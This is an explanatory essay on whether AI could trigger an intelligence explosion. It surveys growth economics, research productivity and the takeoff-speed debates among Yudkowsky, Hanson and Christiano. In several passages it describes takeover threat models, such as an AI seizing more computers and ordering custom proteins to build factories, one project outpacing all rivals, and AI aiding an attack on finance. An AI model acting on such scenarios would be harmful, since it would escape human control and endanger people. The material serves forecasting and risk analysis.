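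Research productivity can fall quickly even when β is low. Productivity in chip research fell by 6.8% a year while chips improved by 35% a year, which gives a β of only 0.2 if λ is 1. The estimate for the whole economy was 3.4, later revised to 3.1. Each 1% improvement therefore makes further growth about 0.2% harder in chips but about 3% harder in the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell so quickly mainly because chips improved so much.

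### What counts as an idea?

These results depend on assuming that an idea raises technology by a fixed percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the paper, asks why that should be the benchmark. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, shows how much the results depend on this assumption. The number of transistors added to a chip each year was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, chip research became about 64,000 times more productive rather than 18 times less productive.

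Bloom and colleagues concede that their title, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", might more accurately ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. This is a fair criticism of the word "ideas", but it doesn't weaken the case against acceleration. A feedback loop strong enough to raise the growth rate by itself should at least keep it constant with a fixed number of researchers, but in chips, even constant growth took a large increase in research effort.

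Guzey and colleagues also criticize how Bloom and colleagues count researchers. Semiconductor companies began doing a lot of other research, and the share of Intel's patents that concerned semiconductors fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% by 2010. Bloom and colleagues allow for this in a narrower count, which reduces the fall in research productivity from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues eliminate the remaining fall by assuming that semiconductor research spread to more uses, that the best people moved to other industries and that older companies became less efficient. They call this exercise hypothetical and find its result implausible, because it implies that doubling the number of transistors still takes no more researchers than it did in 1971.

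Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. If so, research effort grew less than the number of researchers, and research got harder more slowly than it would appear from headcounts. Correcting for this makes the long-run growth predicted by Jones's model 1.85 times as high. But a halving of ability is small beside the eightfold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues find between the 1960s and the 2000s, and their measure already gives less weight to lower-paid researchers.

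A more recent study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), measures invention directly by counting patents. It followed US companies over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research had risen, but that company growth had fallen after allowing for growth in patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that patents per dollar of research have risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data are too variable to be sure that they rose at all.

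One explanation is that each patent now represents a smaller improvement. Jones's recipe model predicts this because steady growth in the model requires ever more ideas. But the number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. This shows that others took up the subject, but it doesn't measure how much the invention raised productivity.

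Asterisk instead points to markets. In the US, less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones, so good inventions may spread less widely than they used to. Research may also have changed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites evidence that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, and that research has become slower and more averse to risk. Some of these problems might be fixable even if a shortage of good ideas is not. Each would reduce the growth that a given amount of research produces.

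### Is scientific progress linear?

The AI researcher François Chollet goes further in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), arguing that science advances by about the same amount in each period, even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the 20th century. He suggests that physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

Chollet illustrates the claim with a simulation of a field that contains 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random importance and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each, and each chooses the remaining discoveries with the greatest total importance that they can complete with that effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries have a total importance of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246.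 Chollet concludes that discovery gets exponentially harder, and that this cancels out exponential growth in the number of scientists.

But Chollet treats two different assumptions as equivalent. The first is that every discovery is equally important and takes twice as much effort as the one before. If the first discovery takes one unit of effort, ten discoveries take 1,023 units and twenty take about a million. Under this assumption, if effort grows exponentially, discoveries arrive at a steady rate, as he says.

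If each researcher instead contributes half as much as the one before, all later researchers together can never contribute more than the first did, so adding researchers only brings the field to its ceiling sooner. This second case is closer to the simulation, where the discoveries eventually run out. Chollet replies that new paradigms keep opening new discoveries, but he models paradigms the same way, so they would run out too. He also admits he had no data when he wrote the essay.

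Some data look linear. US life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, and Guzey and colleagues find that crop yields and US total factor productivity have also grown linearly. But US output per person has risen 29-fold in 200 years, and it would have risen only about fourfold if it had kept growing by the same absolute amount each year as in 1820. Transistor counts are even further from a straight line.

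It is hard to test whether scientific knowledge as a whole has grown linearly, because knowledge has no agreed unit. Growth in Jones's model is exponential, which is linear on a logarithmic scale, so Chollet and Jones could be describing the same history. More importantly, they agree that progress would have been much slower if the number of researchers had not grown rapidly.

### Harder research can still accelerate growth

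Roodman and Davidson accept that research productivity has fallen but deny that this rules out acceleration. They argue that better technology raises output, which can pay for more research. If the extra resources grow faster than the difficulty of research, growth speeds up even though each unit of research achieves less.

In Roodman's illustrative model, machines, people and skills together account for 90% of production, and land, which is fixed, accounts for the other 10%. A 1% improvement in technology first raises output by 1%. If machines, people and skills then also grow by 1%, output rises by another 0.9%. If they grow by that 0.9% too, output rises by a further 0.81%, and so on. The total increase is 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 10%.

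The total is much smaller if some of these inputs don't grow with output. In Roodman's example, each of the three accounts for 30% of production:

| Inputs that grow with output | Eventual rise in output from 1% better technology |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Machines | 1.4% |
| Machines and skills | 2.5% |
| Machines, skills and people | 10% |

Roodman adapts Bloom and colleagues' method to research that uses all kinds of output, not just researchers' time, and estimates β at 4.0. At that value, growth accelerates only if each 1% improvement in technology increases the resources going to research by more than 4%. Only the last row of the table meets this condition.

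This explains why growth first accelerated and then became steady. While population rose with output, the loop could accelerate growth even though research was getting harder. After the demographic transition, extra output brought more machines and education but not more people, and the remaining feedback was too weak to keep growth accelerating. Growth then depended on the balance between research getting harder and research effort growing for other reasons. *Where I have landed on ideas getting harder to find* takes a similar view of this balance and treats the slower growth of the last fifty years as a historical aberration.

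The argument depends heavily on the share of production that relies on things people can't increase, such as land. With a β of 4.0, growth accelerates only if that share is less than a quarter. The 10% share in Roodman's example is well below this limit, but land's one-third share in the earlier example of Kremer's model is above it. Also, the estimate of β comes from the US since 1930 and may not apply to earlier periods.

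Steady growth since 1900 is therefore weak evidence against a future acceleration if people can again turn output into more of every important input. Davidson thinks AI could make this possible by doing the work of people, including researchers. Without such a change, Roodman's example gives no reason to expect growth to accelerate.

### Does output per person measure technology?

All of this evidence about steady growth relies on economic statistics tracking technology. Guzey and colleagues argue that TFP tracks it very badly. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, a period of economic crisis. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its technology had certainly not gone back to the level of 1970.

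Output per person is less erratic but has some of the same faults. It counts what people pay for, so it can miss improvements that cost them nothing. Wikipedia has more than 60 times as many articles as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had, but it is free to read. When readers stopped buying the printed volumes, measured output lost those sales, and Wikipedia added almost nothing to replace them.

Free online services probably don't hide a large acceleration. Statistics for earlier centuries also missed much of the benefit of new products, and correcting only the recent figures would make growth seem to speed up even if it hadn't. To hide an acceleration, the unmeasured share of progress would have to keep growing. It may have grown somewhat as people spent more of their time online, but the effect would have to be very large to turn a century of steady growth into accelerating growth.

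A more basic problem is that output can grow slowly while particular abilities improve very quickly. Nordhaus's estimate implies that computer power increased by a factor of tens of billions between 1940 and 2002. At 2% a year, output per person rises only 3.4-fold in that time. People also need food, housing and care, and faster computers do much less to improve these. Output measures how much technology has improved production as a whole, so it can keep growing at its usual rate even when one technology makes something possible for the first time.

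## Would a mind that can improve itself be a real threshold?

Economic output could keep growing at its usual rate until someone builds a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that this ability would start an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, since people designed it. Good expected this to repeat until human intelligence was far behind.

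The argument gives a good reason to expect one round of improvement, but an explosion also requires that the gains from later rounds not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

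Chalmers supplies the missing premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: for some class of systems, any increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much a mind gains by using its latest improvement to improve itself again.

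### Better tools, same brains

Yudkowsky expects high returns mainly because earlier progress did not alter the human brain. People used the gains from farming, science and computers to support more inventors and make better tools, but they could not use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change how neurons learn. An AI could improve the equivalent parts of itself, so past growth may be a poor guide to what it could do.

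Suppose a customer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming job unless the AI's own memory uses the method being replaced. If it does, the AI can install the new method and do all its later work, including its next redesign, with a better memory.

An old objection is that people have been improving their thinking for thousands of years. Writing extends memory, science corrects mistakes in reasoning, and engineers use computers to design the next computers. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from their 2008 debate about such questions. Hanson argued that growth of one kind had often opened up new kinds of growth, and that self-improving AI might be another example. Yudkowsky replied that feeding more inventors and rewriting one's own code are different processes, even if they turn out to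 have similar effects. A description of history that is too coarse to include the new feedback loop can't show that the loop makes no difference.

The objection does show that feedback from technology to thought is not new, but the feedback could reach a larger share of thinking than before. If tools make half of a research project instantaneous but brains do the other half at their old speed, the project takes half as long, and better tools can't shorten it further. A machine that does all the work and can improve every part of itself does not have this limit.

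### The chain reaction

Even a complete loop can be too weak to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, the outcome depends on k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If k is below 1, the total number of improvements approaches 1/(1 − k). The table shows the total after different numbers of rounds, counting the first improvement as round one.

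| k | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million | no limit |
| 1.1 | 16 | 138,000 | 2 × 10^42 | no limit |

After ten rounds, an observer could hardly tell a k of 0.99 from a k of 1.01, but the first process stops at 100 improvements and the second never stops. A small, smooth change in k can therefore determine whether improvement ever ends, so a real threshold is compatible with continuous progress.

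Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Here k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in stages. After each early stage, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. After the last stage, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

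The reaction was this slow because it depended on a few late neutrons. About 0.6% of the neutrons come from fission products that break down after the fission itself. Without these, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Growth sustains itself only if k is above 1, but its speed also depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes.

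In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, an AI reaches a k well above 1 through quick changes alone, such as rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time these changes run out, it can predict the structure of proteins, and it orders custom proteins from laboratories to build tiny factories. AlphaFold2, a specialised system, has since learned to predict protein structures without an intelligence explosion, so that ability is no longer a good sign of runaway intelligence.

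Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but nobody can yet do the same calculation for minds. Three separate questions are still disputed: whether self-improvement can pass the threshold, how quickly progress would speed up around it, and whether one project could cross it alone.

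### Can k pass 1?

Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. Suppose an AI's gain from working on itself is the natural logarithm of the effort. With 1,000 units of effort it gains 6.9 units, and adding those to its effort raises the gain by only about 0.1%. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic scenario in which engineers build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but it achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries are gone, and even millions of copies add little.

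Yudkowsky points to human evolution as evidence against this. The steps from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and from *Homo erectus* to modern humans each took roughly two million years. If better brains became exponentially harder to find, the second step should have taken much longer. Yudkowsky admits that this is a great simplification. The comparison is also weak evidence about AI, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger along the way, and because finding better brains by mutation may differ in difficulty from designing better software. The argument counts against a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level, but it can't rule one out above it.

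Programs that improve themselves have existed for decades, and the early ones ran out of improvements. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and an optimizing compiler also makes that code run faster. It can compile its own code, but running faster doesn't normally give it new ways to speed up programs. Yudkowsky considers a favourable case in which the extra speed lets it search for more improvements. The compiler becomes 20% faster than the original, then 24%, then 24.8%, and never gets beyond 25%, because each gain is a fifth of the one before (k = 0.2).

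EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, had a more complete loop. It used rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could revise them, including the ones that guided its revisions. It designed fleets that won a war game championship, but its changes eventually stopped leading to enough useful new ones, even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules. A program can therefore rewrite its own rules and still have a k below 1. EURISKO was far less capable than a human programmer, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that matches one.

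In 2008, Yudkowsky drew the stronger conclusion that a self-improving process should either stop almost at once or explode. He argued that progress at a human pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. But in the earlier model where the yearly gain depends on a power of the current level, any power between 0 and 1 gives continued growth at a falling percentage rate, so no precise value is needed. Yudkowsky is right that a machine's pace needn't resemble a human one, but the two could stay fairly close if the machine's improvement depends on slow experiments or factories.

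### Would weaker systems give warning?

Paul Christiano became the main defender of gradual change with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. The post revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already speeds up research and transforms the economy. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Annual growth would therefore reach about 19% before it reached 100%.

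The chain-reaction model partly supports this if we add human researchers, who keep making improvements whatever k is. Suppose they make one improvement per round, and each improvement leads to k more in the next round. If k rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 per round, total progress per round is already 4.7 times the human contribution when k reaches 1. If k rises in steps of 0.01, it is 13 times. Progress accelerates well before the threshold in both cases, and a slower approach gives more warning. But a single redesign could raise k from 0.1 to 1.5, and until then AI would have added only about 10% to human progress.

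Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first but doubts that their effects will be proportionate. An hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining and produced very little power. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. A design that is 95% complete may therefore have much less than 95% of the impact.

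Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they should find and sell many of the intermediate abilities that evolution skipped. This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. Humans can do it because a modest change in the brain gave them abilities that apply to many new tasks, and AI developers could come across a similar change.

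Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether economic output would show that self-improving AI was near. Yudkowsky points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that cutting this to an hour would hardly help patients while testing and approval take months. He therefore expects output to grow at about its usual rate until AI can get around such obstacles, and then to change abruptly. Christiano's forecast could prove wrong about output even if AI research had been speeding up for years.

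People can disagree about how fast AI will advance and still agree about self-improvement. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely even though he expects a gradual approach to it. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human developers might produce large enough leaps before self-improvement matters much. Ability could therefore jump suddenly without a self-sustaining loop, and a loop with a k of 1.01 could cross the threshold without a sudden jump.

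Weaker systems have come first. Ord lists cases in which AI helped write code for new AI systems and found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI. He counts these as recursive self-improvement, although people still did most of the work. Counting them makes the start of the loop gradual almost by definition, but it leaves open how close k is to 1.

### Could one project cross it alone?

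Hanson mainly objects to the idea that a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagines a company that makes tools for making tools. It plans to keep its improvements secret and use them to improve its own work until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knows is the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools depend on thousands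 of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes innovation as mostly small advances, with an occasional bigger one.

A whole economy could pass the chain reaction's threshold while every project in it stays below. Suppose each improvement leads to an average of 1.02 further ones across the economy, but only 5% of those happen inside the project that made the original improvement. The project's own k is then about 0.05. If the project cut itself off from the rest of the economy, its first improvement would lead to hardly any more.

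Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart's loop was too weak for the comparison to hold. A computer helps with only some of the work of inventing better computers, and a mouse doesn't design better mice. He put the advantage from computers at about 10%. Hanson found this implausibly low for modern office work, but Yudkowsky meant only the gains that people can reinvest in making better tools. Yudkowsky suggests the result might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

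An AI project could also produce a larger share of its improvements internally than Engelbart could. If it can run thousands of copies of a capable AI researcher, it has something like Hanson's large community inside one organisation. Its k could then approach the wider economy's. This works better for software that the copies can test themselves than for products whose faults appear only when millions of people use them. Engelbart's failure is therefore much weaker evidence against a project that can copy its researchers than against a small team of people with better tools.

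Rivals might still keep up. Hanson expects a smaller lead when information leaks, when competitors share technical standards, and when quality depends on many small choices instead of a few crucial ones. He thinks leaks explain why the advantages of farming and industry spread more evenly than those of earlier forms of life, one of which seems to have eliminated all its rivals. Yudkowsky adds that the lead also depends on how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvements to itself. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Chimpanzees could not copy human brains the way farmers could copy a neighbour's methods. An AI is software, so rivals who obtained it could copy it easily, but its owner can keep it secret more easily than a farmer can hide the methods used in a field.

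## Does automating research speed progress gradually or suddenly?

Unlike a human researcher, an AI researcher is something a company can copy. A company with more money can buy more chips and run more copies, and better software lets it run more copies on the chips it already has. AI could therefore restore Kremer's loop between output and ideas, which broke when richer families began to have fewer children.

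The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers, but automation could give them many more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate is based on OpenAI's computers generating about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and on AI systems having used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that they worked on for up to eight hours. It assumes that AI as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems.

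Adding millions of researchers would speed up progress once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to add researchers faster than research gets harder.

### How strong does the loop have to be?

Chan and colleagues start from Jones's equation and, like Ord, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the quality of its software doubles the number of researchers. If A is the quality of the software and c is a constant, this gives:

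growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers keeps rising, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

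In their worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A makes growth 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly as long as recent software improvements have taken to double the efficiency of AI training. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After about 17 months, growth is ten times as fast as at the start.

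Even this explosion starts gradually. Growth takes more than nine months to reach twice its original pace, then less than eight more to reach ten times its original pace. The progress made over the whole 17 months would have taken a little over three years at the original pace.

The result depends heavily on the gap between λ and β. The table uses the same first doubling of 4.5 months throughout.

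| λ − β | Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | Time until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2 | 8 months |
| 0.39 | × 1.31 | 17 months |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | 5 years |
| 0.01 | × 1.007 | 49 years |
| 0 | none | never |
| −0.1 | × 0.93 | never (it halves in about 5 years) |

The estimates are too uncertain to say which row applies. The central estimates of λ/β for the three fields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of them the 90% range extends below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have required bigger computers too. That would make the estimates of λ/β too high.

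A λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but the speed should less than double because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would slow down slightly. But past data determine the ratio of λ to β better than either value separately, so lowering both is more reasonable. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.72, growth still becomes ten times as fast, which takes about 23 months.

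The formula also ignores how long research takes. At ten times today's pace, software would double in quality every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more, so most of the improvements would have to come from changes to existing models. The formula reaches infinity after 19 months, which Ord's theorem rules out if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

Experiments are another possible obstacle, because automated researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips probably can't support an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

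### More researchers or better ones?

In this model, a better AI is equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that are all necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing power.

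Making AI more efficient at the tasks it can already do isn't enough to sustain explosive progress. Suppose research requires its tasks in fixed proportions and AI can do 90% of them. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, human researchers still have to do the remaining 10%, so moving them all to those tasks makes research at most ten times as fast. If AI can do 99%, the limit is a hundred times. For research to keep accelerating, the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking.

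Capability alone fails for a different reason. If the number of chips and their efficiency stay fixed, so does the amount of labour they supply, and assigning them more kinds of task only spreads that labour more thinly.

Tadepalli measures the return on each kind of progress, efficiency and capability, by how many times it doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Capability is measured by the limit that human-only tasks place on the speed of research. Progress accelerates by itself only if both returns are above 1, and the lower return determines how strongly it accelerates. When AI does all the research, the efficiency return is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

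For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Somewhat less than half of that growth came from better software, and each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. These figures give a return of 3.45.

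Both conditions hold on these figures, but efficiency meets its condition by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Published estimates of efficiency gains range from 9% to more than threefold a year. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of cases, so the cost of running AI may be a better warning sign than the difficulty of the tasks it can do.

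The capability estimate assumes that research in general resembles METR's software and research tasks, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. But the model shows that an explosion doesn't require AI to take over all research. People keep some of the tasks at every level of technology, and growth can still run to infinity if their share shrinks fast enough.

### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

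*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes algorithms more efficient. The paper multiplies the strengths of these three effects to find how much one pass through the loop strengthens the original improvement. If the gain is large enough, progress accelerates even with no extra people or chips.

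They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. Algorithms have recently improved about as fast as research effort has grown, so the loop sustains itself only if 6.5 more points also raise research effort about 2.7-fold. That is roughly 15% more research effort per point, and one point is about the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

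The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, whereas in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Its models gained about 16 points in between, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate, because it relies on self-reports and because faster engineers speed up only part of the research.

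They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold. It would also be easy to mistake a temporary speedup for a self-sustaining loop. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computation for that step makes training 33% more efficient, and halving it again makes training a further 20% more efficient. But improving that step alone can never make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally.

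Acceleration could also be confined to AI research. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI can practise such tasks and improve with little help. It may improve more slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities are enough for AI to keep improving AI, so AI research could accelerate sharply while the economy grows at its usual pace.

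### Loops that run through factories

Software is only one way for AI to produce more AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, describe three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and ways of training AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

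The software loop is the fastest because it doesn't have to wait for manufacturing or new factories.

Several loops can sustain an acceleration together even if none can do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues derive that this happens in an economy that reinvests in AI when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. If the software loop has a strength of 0.8 and the loops through extra chips and data add 0.3, the total of 1.1 is enough. But progress then depends partly on how fast people or robots can build things, so it would probably accelerate over years, not months. A sudden explosion is more likely if the software loop can sustain the acceleration alone.

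### Why the economy might respond slowly

Jones's own forecasts are much more gradual. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that automating intelligence may well accelerate growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and limits the output of the whole process. Desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

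Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into numbers. Suppose AI makes a share s of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 0, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all, and at 1 or above, no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The last row of the table applies their formula to a more extreme case.

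| What becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| Work done with the mind (a third) | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| 90% of the economy | × 2.7 | × 10 | × 1,000 |

With a σ of 0.3, unlimited free mental work would make the economy only 19% larger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that companies and governments need time to reorganize, which can be another weak link.

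Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on a study of past automation. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If a task costs $10 with either a worker or a machine, and the machine then gets 3% better every year, the task costs about $5 after 23 years.

To measure how far automation had spread, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of them machines did at different dates. For private business in the US, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks left to people would have held back everything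 else.

This figure is uncertain, partly because it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. The reliance on ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation spread is a bigger problem. In the main estimate, machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, this minimum lead would drop to 0.1 points, and little of the explanation for past growth would remain.

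### Two forecasts

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

In one scenario, AI continues the automation of the past. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. Growth after that depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at them. The two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so people could not tell from economic statistics in this period whether an explosion was coming.

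In the other version, machines improve as quickly across the whole economy as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Weak links delay the explosion even in this fast version. The feedback has a strength of 2.06, about twice what is needed for an explosion. A single equation of the form dA/dt = kA^r with the same strength and initial growth rate would reach infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 because people must do some of the work until machines take over the last tasks.

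The fast version is better understood as a thought experiment than as a forecast, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the US average. The numbers also change between drafts. Growth reaches just under 10% in the March draft and 13% in slides Jones presented in May 2026. The blog Bayesian Investor dates the 13% figure to 2040.

Harm can arrive more suddenly than growth. Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can cause great damage. AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it made the economy much larger.

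### Will the weak links last?

Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but doubt that people will remain the weak links for long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that almost nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, all ideas form a single stock that raises productivity across tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, the tasks that hold back production are the most profitable ones to improve, so companies should direct their research there. A single stock of ideas also can't represent AI that mainly improves AI.

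Coey suggests adding digital workers whose number grows with investment, because the slow growth of human labour is the main limit on growth in the model. AI might also help people with the tasks they keep, rather than only replacing them at others. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" but doesn't build one, so it is unclear how much these changes would speed up growth.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because of a different forecast for robots. The blog expects them to match people at general physical work by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on. Energy and other physical limits would then become the weak links.

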